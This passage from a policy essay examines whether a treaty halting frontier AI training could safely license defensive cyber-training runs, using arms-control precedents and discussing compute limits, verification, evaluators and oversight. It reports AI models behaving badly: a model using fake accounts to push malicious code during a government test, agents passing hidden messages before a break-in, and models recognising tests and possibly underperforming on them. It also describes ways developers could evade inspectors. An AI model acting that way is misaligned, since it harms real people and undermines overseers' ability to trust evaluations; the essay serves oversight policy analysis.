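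A state must tell the OPCW, the body that enforces the convention, before it opens a small-scale facility. OPCW (2020) noted that the same declaration rules would apply to chemicals that member states had just added to the list. States have declared fewer than thirty sites of all these kinds, and inspectors visit them regularly. Countries have still been able to develop protective equipment under these limits.

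However, the limits constrain only those who declare what they make. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent, less than six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stocks. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Member states later added Novichoks and other chemicals to the list.

The one-tonne limit also applies to each state separately, so the convention's 193 members could in principle hold 193 tonnes between them. They have never come close to that total, because few of them want nerve agents. Many more states might want a licensed AI model, and a limit of one per state could lead to dozens of models.

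The limit on vessel size is the most useful part for AI, because a facility with small vessels can't produce much even if its staff want to. A limit on chips would restrict training in the same way. At the 40% efficiency assumed for the model licence, 100 H100s running all year would perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for seven runs of the size in the model licence, at about 47 days each.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

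The United States let the agency in charge of the work decide on exceptions when it paused some gain-of-function research. This research gives a virus new abilities, sometimes to learn how it might start a pandemic. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

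The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security." The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded most of the affected work. Its director, Francis Collins, told the New York Times in 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had since made exceptions for ten of them. Five were on influenza and five on MERS.

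The pause was very broad, which could explain an exception rate of almost half, though the agency may also have been too generous to scientists it had already chosen to fund. Some of the MERS researchers had a good reason for an exception, because they were adapting the virus to infect mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines. A training halt that covered a lot of harmless work would create similar pressure to grant exceptions, and officials who spent their time approving easy cases might become less careful with hard ones.

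The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department began requiring a review of such projects before they were funded. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order covers many more germs and toxins than the 2014 pause. Agency heads can make exceptions, but they must report each one to the White House science office, which reviews it with the national security adviser and other agencies. The order also ends American funding for such research in countries of concern, including China and Iran.

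Under the new review, the agency paying for the research no longer decides alone. But the order dropped the 2014 requirement of urgent necessity without replacing it with another test. The reviewers also work for the same government as the agency, so their approval would reassure Americans more than it would a rival state.

### What kept exemptions small

| Exemption | Fixed total | Outside review | Proof that no alternative exists | Expiry | Result |
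|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Yes, set for each year | Yes | Yes | One year | 16,050 tonnes in 2005, 2.85 in 2025 |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | No | No | No | None | About 8,000 tonnes in 2024 |
| Most dangerous chemicals | One tonne per state | Inspection, but no approval | No | None | Fewer than thirty declared sites |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 to 2017 | No | No | Urgent need only | None set | 10 of 21 projects |

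Expiry and proof of need seem to have mattered most for methyl bromide. Each exemption covered a particular year, so governments had to submit new evidence of need as alternatives improved. A permanent exemption granted in 2005 might have been justified at the time but remained in force long after most growers could have managed without it.

The equivalent proof for a training licence would be a trial in which the applicant gave the best existing model the same task, with good tools and ample computing time, and showed that it still failed. Outside experts would have to choose the model and the tools, because the applicant could easily set up the trial so that the existing model did badly.

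A fixed total would limit the amount of licensed training even when every application looks reasonable. Suppose the United States and China allowed 10^24 FLOP of licensed training a year for the whole world, the MIRI draft's limit for one new model. That would cover six runs of the size in the model licence, and a seventh applicant would have to show that its project was more valuable than one of the six. Like the ceiling in each licence, the total should fall as training methods improve.

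Without a cap on the number of licences, each one granted would make the next easier to justify, although any cap would be partly arbitrary, and a low one could stop a training run that defenders badly needed.

### A shared defensive laboratory

A shared laboratory would physically limit the total through the equipment it has. It could have 100 training chips, one existing model to improve, and a yearly programme of work proposed by software maintainers. The United States and China would approve the programme once a year instead of approving each run, though either could still stop a run. Defenders anywhere could use the finished model through a hosted service running on separate chips.

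Scher and colleagues list a joint global AI project among others' proposals for avoiding a race. They prefer a halt, and suggest that a globally monitored project could be one condition for ending it. A laboratory that only trained models to repair software would be much smaller, but it would still be an advanced AI project operating while everyone else had stopped, and its managers would have a reason to ask for more chips.

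The laboratory would first need a model to work on. Anthropic or OpenAI might refuse to hand over its best model, and American officials might forbid the transfer. An open-weight model would avoid this problem, because anyone can already download it. But open-weight models would probably still trail the best closed ones, so the laboratory might spend its first year producing a model no better than what selected defenders already had, though it could offer that model to far more defenders.

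Secrecy would be another difficulty. Governments would not send classified software to a site with foreign staff, so the laboratory would serve mainly open-source and commercial software. Staff on loan from governments might also pass details of unpatched flaws back to them. This problem would be worse if the technical body in the MIRI draft ran the laboratory. The draft requires that body to give the United States and China all its information relevant to compliance, unfiltered, which could include exploits and test results. A separate organisation should therefore run the laboratory, under a rule that details of flaws go only to the maintainers who can fix them.

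A single laboratory would train one project at a time, so at 47 days per run, an urgent project might wait weeks for the previous one to finish. More chips would shorten the wait, but would also raise the limit on what the laboratory could train. Leaving some time free in each year's programme might be better.

Poorer states would probably do better under this arrangement than under company licences, since they could use the model without being able to train one. But they would still depend on whoever set the priorities. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to phase out methyl bromide and helped pay for alternatives through a common fund. By the 2015 deadline, they had replaced 91.5% of the uses covered by the ban, largely because of funded projects, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. To reduce poorer states' dependence, a similar fund could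 pay people there to check the model's findings and install patches, and the laboratory could reserve part of its programme for software that those states rely on.

The laboratory would also reduce the advantage of incumbent companies. If companies held the licences, those with secure sites and experienced staff would win most of them, and past success would help them win more. The methyl bromide experts used each country's last approved amount as the starting point for its next request, which suited established users. A shared laboratory would have no product to sell, but it would have to recruit from the same few companies, and its staff could later take what they had learned back to their old employers. A temporary ban on returning to frontier AI work would limit this but deter many of the best candidates.

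If one laboratory carried out the few large training runs that might deserve an exemption, it would be easier to limit and inspect than half a dozen companies. The main weakness of using a single laboratory is that defenders would have no alternative if it were badly run or if a dispute between the United States and China shut it down.

### An emergency waiver

The Montreal Protocol also allows for emergencies. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency by notifying the secretariat. Experts then judge the use against the normal criteria and report to the next meeting of the treaty's members. Twenty tonnes was about 0.1 per cent of the critical uses approved for 2005, so a country that abused the rule could do little harm.

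Review after the event is riskier for AI, because by then the model exists. The MIRI draft's emergency power to change the training thresholds for thirty days is also poorly suited, because a higher threshold would apply to every developer in the coalition, not only the one responding to the emergency. In thirty days, a developer with 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP, ten times the draft's usual ceiling for post-training. A waiver should therefore name one developer and limit the computation as well as the time.

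The safest kind of emergency licence would speed up approval without raising any limits. In an emergency, American and Chinese inspectors could have 24 hours to object to a post-training run of up to 10^23 FLOP at a site they had already inspected. The developer would lock the model when the emergency ended, and would delete it unless a later review found that the run had met the normal conditions for a licence.

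The treaty would also have to define an emergency narrowly. Attackers use zero-days all the time, so a waiver that any zero-day could trigger would almost always be in force. It would be better to require a widespread attack using a kind of flaw that existing models had proved unable to find or repair.

Few attacks would meet that test. WannaCry would not have, because a patch already existed and a new model would not have helped the victims who hadn't installed it. Even when no patch exists, programmers using an existing model could often write one before a developer had gathered enough examples to train a new model. A waiver would be most useful if a new class of flaw appeared in many programs at once and defenders expected repairs to take months.

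## Could inspectors tell a licensed run from a forbidden one?

Inspectors could probably confirm that a training run matched its declaration if they controlled the site. They would find it harder to confirm that the run was defensive, and they could easily miss a small run at an undeclared site.

### What inspectors can observe

| Evidence | Size of the run | Training method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
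| Chips and network cables | Upper limit | Whether large-scale training is possible | Nothing |
| Power and heat | Rough estimate | Very little | Nothing |
| Computation records | Close estimate, if the records are true | Split between producing attempts and updating the model | Very little |
| Training code | Planned size | Nearly everything | Little |
| Data and tasks | Number of tasks | Some | A good deal |
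| Training environments and graders | Little | Some | The most, because they determine which behaviour earns a reward |
| Intermediate versions of the model | Little | Little | Which abilities are improving |
| Outputs, including attempts at tasks | Number of attempts | Some | What the model did to earn its rewards |

Inspectors can measure chips, power and heat without seeing any secrets, but they learn almost nothing about a training run's purpose from these measurements. The best evidence of purpose is material a developer would want to keep private.

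### Counting chips and computation

The MIRI draft starts with the chips. Scher and colleagues set out a procedure that would work roughly like this:

1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government finds every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and moves it to a declared site. It gives the technical body a register of the chips, with locations and, where possible, serial numbers.
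2. The government updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips.
3. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to a declared site.
4. Each site's operator declares what its chips are doing. Inspectors compare this with camera footage, power use, heat and network traffic.
5. If inspectors still can't rule out forbidden training, the operator has to switch the chips off.

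Inspectors in other fields already do much of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Monitors built into AI chips are less advanced. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing monitors that could withstand covert tampering by a government would take two to five years, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. They expect that owners could get around the security of current chips, so inspectors would have to be on site.

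Even there, power meters would give only a rough measure of computation. The invented company's licence allows 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes 1,000 H100s just under five days at 40% of full speed. If the company's engineers raised that to 50%, the chips would perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP in the same time, a quarter more than the licence allows, and the meters might show little difference. Inspectors would therefore need the company's records and a way to check them.

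### Reviewing code and re-running the record

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would read the training code before a run above 10^22 FLOP and check that every method was on the approved list. They could then take a cryptographic fingerprint of the code so they would notice if the company ran different code. Reading code is ordinary work for a skilled programmer, but the approved list does not exist yet, and someone would have to decide how much an approved method can change before it counts as a new one.

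The draft also mentions re-running a developer's declared work to confirm the declaration, without describing how. One way would be the following:

1. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, and records the code, data and random choices it used in between.
2. Inspectors pick some of the intervals at random.
3. They load the saved copy from the start of each interval and repeat the recorded training on chips they trust.
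4. They compare the result with the developer's copy from the end of the interval. If the two nearly match, the record is probably true.

Suppose the company divides its run into 100 intervals and falsifies the records of ten. Inspectors who re-run five intervals have about a 42% chance of picking at least one false record. Re-running twenty raises the chance to 90% and takes about one extra day on 1,000 H100s.

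Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, because the model's attempts depend partly on chance and on how the target programs respond. Inspectors could instead treat the recorded attempts as data, repeat the updates the developer made from them, and rerun the grader on a sample to see whether the scores matched. Rounding errors differ slightly between chips, so both sides would have to agree beforehand how close a match had to be.

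In November 2025, Scher and colleagues described research on AI verification as nascent. Re-running the declared training is a sensible idea, but a treaty could not rely on it until someone had tried it on large reinforcement learning runs. It would also confirm only the run the developer had declared. To rule out a second run at the same site, inspectors would have to account for all the time the chips were busy.

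### Why post-training is harder to watch

Pre-training a leading model requires a very large site. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

Post-training can use far fewer chips. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside the monitoring system. The table shows how long those chips would take at the 40% efficiency assumed for the model licence. The last column uses the draft's more optimistic assumptions of 50% efficiency and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

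| Size of run | 16 H100s at 40% | 16 H100s on the draft's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (needs approval above this) | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ceiling) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the model licence) | Nearly 10 months | Nearly 4 months |
| 10^24 FLOP (ceiling for a new model) | 5 years | 2 years |

The limit on unmonitored chips therefore works fairly well against training large new models, but poorly against post-training. In less than a year, someone with 16 chips could secretly do as much training as the model licence permits. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would not be monitoring those chips.

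Reinforcement learning is also hard to recognise at sites that inspectors do watch. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow network cables could limit a site to running existing models, because training with 2025 methods needed much faster connections between chips than inference did. But most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, so a site where an existing model searches customers' code for flaws could look much like one where the model is producing attempts for training.

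Inspectors could tell a licensed run from a forbidden one by fingerprinting the model's weights at random times. Running a model doesn't change its weights, so a changed fingerprint would indicate training. This would work for the models inspectors knew about, but it wouldn't show whether someone had used the saved attempts to train another copy elsewhere.

For undeclared sites, the draft relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. It would void contracts that stop employees from reporting violations and would offer whistleblowers asylum. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. But the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites.

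### Matching a declaration and judging its purpose

A run could pass all these checks and still not be defensive. Suppose a company declares 10,000 repair tasks, and inspectors confirm that it used those tasks, the approved code and the permitted computation. But 6,000 of the tasks involve routers from one manufacturer, whose customers are mostly in a rival country. The company may have a good reason, such as a contract with the manufacturer, or it may be teaching the model those routers' weaknesses so that it can attack them.

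Inspectors would have to judge a run's purpose by comparing the run with its stated aim, as the judges in the whaling case did with Japan's catch. They could check whether the tasks resemble the software that the licence's named users maintain, and whether the grader rewards anything besides a working repair. They could also read a sample of the model's attempts to look for break-ins that earned a reward, and measure whether the model's ability to write exploits had grown faster than its ability to repair flaws.

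This evidence would let inspectors certify that the company rewarded only repairs, that the tasks fitted the defensive aim, and that the model's measured ability to attack stayed below the licence's limit. It would not establish what the company privately intended.

Testing the finished model would not show whether the run was licensed or forbidden either. Mythos 5, for example, is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. An inspector who tested Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5 would learn a lot about the safeguards and much less about what the training had produced.

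### Testing the model during training

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could ask for intermediate versions of the model and test them at its own facilities or at a monitored site. For a cyber licence, testers would switch off each version's safeguards and compare its repairs and exploits with the starting model's. AI companies and government institutes already run tests like these, so the method is more mature than re-running.

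Testing an advanced cyber model is itself dangerous. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute left the internet connection on so that the model would have the same tools as an attacker. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

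AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, limited internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. The licensing body's laboratory would need the same isolation as the developer's site. If an accident closed the laboratory for two months, the licensed run, which needs only five days of computing, would have to wait or go ahead untested.

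### When the model suspects a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it thinks someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

During its own audits, Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal workings for signs of this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

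These results don't show that Mythos 5.2 hid its abilities, but a licence that depended on capability tests would have to allow for that possibility. For example, the model licence might require a run to stop if the AI can exploit at least 15 of 100 recent flaws. Suppose the AI can exploit 20 but suspects it is being tested and makes no real effort on a third of those. It would score about 13, and the run would continue.

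The uncertainty affects only low scores. A working exploit proves that the model has the skill, whether or not it recognized the test, while a model that fails may lack the skill or may not have tried. A high score can therefore give inspectors a good reason to stop a run, but a low score is only weak evidence that the run is safe.

Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by briefly training a copy of the model to write exploits, with rewards for performing as well as it can. This would create the kind of model that the licence forbids, so they would have to train the copy on an isolated machine and delete it afterwards. They could also compare the test results with the model's attempts during training, or examine its internal workings as Anthropic did.

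Reading the model's written reasoning, another common method, may become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

A developer might also dismiss an alarming result by saying the model thought it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this excuse by recreating AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and a licence should require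 the same.

Experts may still disagree about what a result means. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested. A licensing body with American and Chinese inspectors would find such disputes harder to settle.

### Evaluators inside companies

Some problems are easier to notice from inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who would be outsiders with ongoing access like that of employees. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

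Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This fits OpenAI's account, in which agents began leaving each other messages two months before the break-in. Apollo, a research organisation that tests AI models, is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the idea. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

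Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies went from proposal to practice in autumn 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

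METR's work on Mythos 5.2 illustrates why access matters. METR (2026) based its pre-release observations on remote use of the model and some information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the published summary. For a broader view of how far AI has automated research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information.

Critics doubt that such evaluators can restrain a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

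The worry about authority is well founded while access is voluntary. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

A treaty could remove that weakness by making access a condition of the licence, so a company that shut out its evaluators would have to stop training. The other two objections would remain. Few people can judge a large reinforcement learning run, and most of them have worked for the companies or know people who do. Limiting the number of licences would help, because six runs a year with six evaluators each would need at most 36 people.

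The MIRI draft would place American and Chinese auditors inside some high-risk organisations to check for forbidden research. These auditors would be much more independent of the company than METR is, but the company would have a rival government's staff in its offices. For a cyber licence, it would be better for the licensing body to employ the evaluators and bar them from working for any government for some years afterwards.

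### Keeping flaws secret from the inspectors

The MIRI draft requires developers to show the technical body all their training code and data. For a cyber run, the data might include a bank's private source code or unpatched flaws. The draft protects this material mainly by having staff read it under supervision, logging what they open, and letting the developer guard against copying. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

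These rules would work well for source code, because nobody can memorise a million lines, but much less well for a flaw, which an inspector might be able to describe in one sentence. The FFmpeg flaw, for example, is that the count of slices can reach the number that means "no slice yet", and a skilled attacker could probably work out the rest from that.

The draft adds to this risk because it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. But the draft also denies governments access to models they didn't train, and lets the technical body give them only a summary of test results. Negotiators would have to decide which rule prevails, and neither government would want the secrecy of its unpatched flaws to depend on that decision.

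The simplest precaution would be to keep unpatched flaws out of the training data. Developers have tens of thousands of patched ones to use instead, and inspectors could read those freely. But a model may find new flaws while it practises, so the record of its attempts could still contain secrets. Astra, for example, found two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for.

Delayed disclosure would deal with some of these. The developer would seal the sensitive records, give inspectors a fingerprint of them, and open them once a patch was out. Inspectors could then confirm that nobody had altered the records. But serious open-source flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and the licensed run takes five days, so inspectors would often read the records after training had ended. Maintainers might never patch some flaws. A licence could limit sealed records to a small share of the total and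 keep the finished model locked until inspectors had read most of them.

Automated checks would be quicker. A program inside the site could read every task and attempt, then give inspectors only a short result, such as the number of attempts that were rewarded for breaking into something. The MIRI draft already allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

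Anthropic has shown that a company can search hundreds of millions of transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The company found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had left out, from models that also had internet access. It then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

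The first scan missed the fourth incident because nobody had given it the right transcripts, and an automated check in a licensed facility could fail in the same way. Inspectors would have to make sure the check received every record, for example by comparing the number of attempts it processed with the amount of computation the chips performed. They could also plant a few forbidden tasks among the real ones to see how many it detected.

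The United States and China would each distrust a checking program written by the other, so each could supply its own. Both programs could run inside the site with no outside connection, and a human inspector would look only where their results differed. The inspector would still see some secrets, but far fewer than if they read everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a similar compromise, in which evaluators see material that the company can't publish and then report their evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Under a treaty, the licensing body should decide what to remove. It should allow a developer to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, but never the fact that a run had broken its licence.

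## Would the exemption defeat the halt?

Even if every licensed run passed inspection, the runs together could still undo the halt. How easily this could happen depends on what states want the halt to prevent.

### A halt triggered by cyber ability

If offensive cyber ability had triggered the halt, an exemption would license that same ability and could only change who held it. Only licensed developers and their vetted users would advance beyond their current level.

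The exemption would help defenders only if everyone else stayed at the level where the halt stopped them. Without a halt, open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed models. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a later version, GLM 5.3, producing working exploits for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a warning from the cyber agencies of the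 Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can restrict powerful offensive abilities to well-meaning users.

That may be true of the abilities open models already have. It is less clear for the newest abilities, because AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If a halt stopped open-weight developers too, abilities beyond those of current open models would stay with a few companies. If it didn't, the halt would already have failed, though an exemption might help defenders keep up.

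Under a cyber trigger, a licence for a general model that writes better exploits would defeat the halt directly, but a licence for a model that only repairs software would not, as long as tests showed that its ability to write exploits hadn't grown.

### A halt to prevent superintelligence

If states want the halt to prevent superintelligence, whether the exemption defeats it depends on how much general capability the licensed runs add. A somewhat better hacking model is a lesser problem.

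Suppose the best model was gaining 12 points a year on some broad test before the halt, and each licensed run adds one point of general ability as a side effect. If six developers each train a different model once, the best model gains about one point. If a shared laboratory trains the same model six times, that model could gain six points that year, half the rate before the halt.

Keeping a single model in one laboratory limits how many people could misuse or steal it, but training that model repeatedly brings it closer to superintelligence. A treaty could resolve this by requiring the laboratory to start each project from the same pre-halt model. Gains would then not accumulate from one project to the next, but the laboratory would discard useful defensive training each time.

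### Ordinary training under a defensive label

Someone who expects developers to abuse the exemption could argue as follows:

1. Developers would still profit from better general models during a halt.
2. Training on security tasks looks a lot like training on ordinary programming.
3. Whoever decides that a run is defensive will rely on the developer's account or share its interests.
4. Developers will therefore continue their ordinary training and call it defensive.

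A treaty can do the most to weaken the third premise. Japan could call its whaling scientific for decades because it approved its own permits, and it lost its case once outside judges compared the catch with the research. A low compute ceiling also weakens the first premise. The invented company's licence allows about a six-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP, which would be a small reward for an elaborate deception.

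The argument that an exemption would defeat the halt is very strong against a standing exemption that developers apply to themselves. It is much weaker against individual licences for small runs, though these would still allow some training in general programming, because a model needs that skill to repair software well.

### General ability from licensed runs

Capability spillover could do more harm than a small gain in test scores would suggest. Finding vulnerabilities and doing AI research both involve writing code, running experiments and recovering from failures. If licensed training made a model better at all of these, people could use it, without training it further, to invent more efficient training methods, which would make the halt's limits on computation less effective.

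The evidence for the first step is indirect and comes mainly from the experiment in which office tasks made a model better at software engineering. But a licensing body shouldn't wait for proof, because it can include AI research tasks in the tests used to decide when to stop a run.

The hosted service in the model licence would help too, since its records would show if anyone used the finished model for AI research. This protection depends on custody of the weights, because a thief or a determined government that took them could use the model for anything.

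### More licences and matching demands

Applicants that the licensing body refuses will point to similar ones it approved, and users who depend on licensed models will ask for more of them. A yearly cap would hold up better under this pressure than case-by-case judgement, as the two methyl bromide exemptions suggest, but the governments that set the cap could also raise it.

Rivalry gives governments a reason to ask for ever larger training runs. Suppose an American company gets a licence to train a model for power companies. Chinese officials can't be sure that the NSA won't use the model, so they ask for a licence for a run 20% larger, in case the Americans are cheating. The Americans respond in the same way. Each increase is small, but after 13 of them the runs are more than ten times as large as the first.

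Amodei tells people who cite China as a reason not to slow down that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he criticises much of the rest of Amodei's approach. This is a good answer for Americans, but it would not reassure Chinese officials, who could cite the same American lead as a reason for a larger licence.

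The governments could avoid the spiral by sharing a model or by requiring that all patches go to maintainers at the same time. Neither government would then have a private advantage for the other to match. This works for commercial and open-source software, but classified military systems would have to rely on existing models.

### The same argument from other fields

A company could ask to train a model that designs dangerous viruses so that it could prepare vaccines in advance, and a defence ministry could ask for one that plans drone attacks to test its air defences. American officials used much the same reasoning in 2001 to defend their secret germ-weapon projects. Taken far enough, it would justify building a superintelligence to protect against somebody else's.

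A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, and it removes a flaw from every machine that installs it. By contrast, Scher and colleagues name biological weapons as a possible case where attack stays cheap and adequate defence is infeasible. Negotiators could therefore require applicants to show that defence in their field can eventually overtake attack.

However, experts would disagree about many fields, and a government could always find some experts who supported its application. The treaty could more simply name cyber defence as the only exempt field and require an amendment to add others. That limit would be partly arbitrary, but a licensing body couldn't gradually loosen it.

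### Teams and chips kept ready

A state that planned to leave the halt would want trained staff and working equipment, and licensed projects would give it some of both. Scher and colleagues see a similar risk in their own plan, which leaves AI chips in existence. A country that broke the agreement might build dangerous AI before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that supply them might delay that country by a decade or more. They accept the risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they trust inspection and enforcement to deter violations.

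Compared with that risk, the exemption adds little hardware. At the efficiency assumed for the model licence, a shared laboratory with 100 H100s would need about 80 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A company that had been running existing models on 100,000 H100s could do it in a month. The halt would leave the company's chips in place with or without an exemption.

The staff are a more serious concern. After five years of the halt, most engineers would be out of practice at large reinforcement learning runs, but those on licensed projects would not. The state that employed the licensed engineers would have a head start. An international laboratory would at least give both sides' engineers the same experience, and each side would know which of the other's engineers had it.

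### How a fixed ceiling grows

All of these replies rely on a low limit on computation, and better training methods would make any fixed limit more generous. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run of C FLOP can achieve what once took C × g^t. A fixed ceiling therefore buys ten times its original value when g^t = 10, which gives

t = log 10 ÷ log g

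A tenfold gain would take about 25 months at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use, or about 15 months at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025. After that, training with the model licence's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would achieve as much as training with 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP did at the start, which is more than the MIRI draft would allow even for a new model.

A ban on research would slow this, but nobody knows by how much. The lower two rates in the table are invented examples of what a fairly successful ban and a very successful one might achieve. The last column gives the ceiling that would keep the licence's value constant.

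| Yearly gain (g) | Time until a fixed ceiling buys ten times as much | Ceiling needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 months | 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 3 | 25 months | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 1.2 | 12.6 years | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a research ban because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. But existing models can do some of the same work, and a government can't interview a model's millions of copies. Researchers could also make progress in secret, using small experiments that need no approval.

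Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2. If a similar invention appeared during a halt, a ceiling that fell threefold a year would take almost two years to fall by the same factor.

The licensing body can respond faster to a new method by keeping it off the approved list, so that licensed runs gain nothing from it while the body works out a lower ceiling. For methods already on the list, the body could regularly train a small reference model to a set score and measure the computation used. If it adjusted the ceiling once a year and g were 6, the last run before each adjustment could achieve six times as much as intended. Quarterly adjustments would keep the excess under 60%.

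At g = 3, the falling ceiling in the model licence would drop below 10^22 FLOP, the size that needs no approval, after about two and a half years. Any developer could then do equally useful training without a licence. To prevent this, the MIRI draft's general limits would have to fall too, as would its limit on unmonitored chips, from 16 H100s to one over the same period. Scher and colleagues warn that, without a research ban, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Growing efficiency therefore threatens the whole halt, even if no cyber training is licensed.

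### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The closest precedent for the exemption concerns peaceful nuclear explosions, a technology even harder to separate from its military use. In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use these explosions to dig canals and harbours, free natural gas from rock and hollow out underground storage. The United States carried out 27 such tests between 1961 and 1973, one of which left a crater in Nevada nearly 400 metres wide. The Soviet Union set off about 120, and in 1966 used one to put out a gas-well fire that had burned for almost three years.

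A nuclear explosive that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, therefore forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. Article V instead promises that a nuclear power will carry out peaceful explosions for these states, so that they can benefit without owning the device. The explosions would take place under international observation, and the nuclear power would offer them without discrimination and not charge for research and development. No country used this service.

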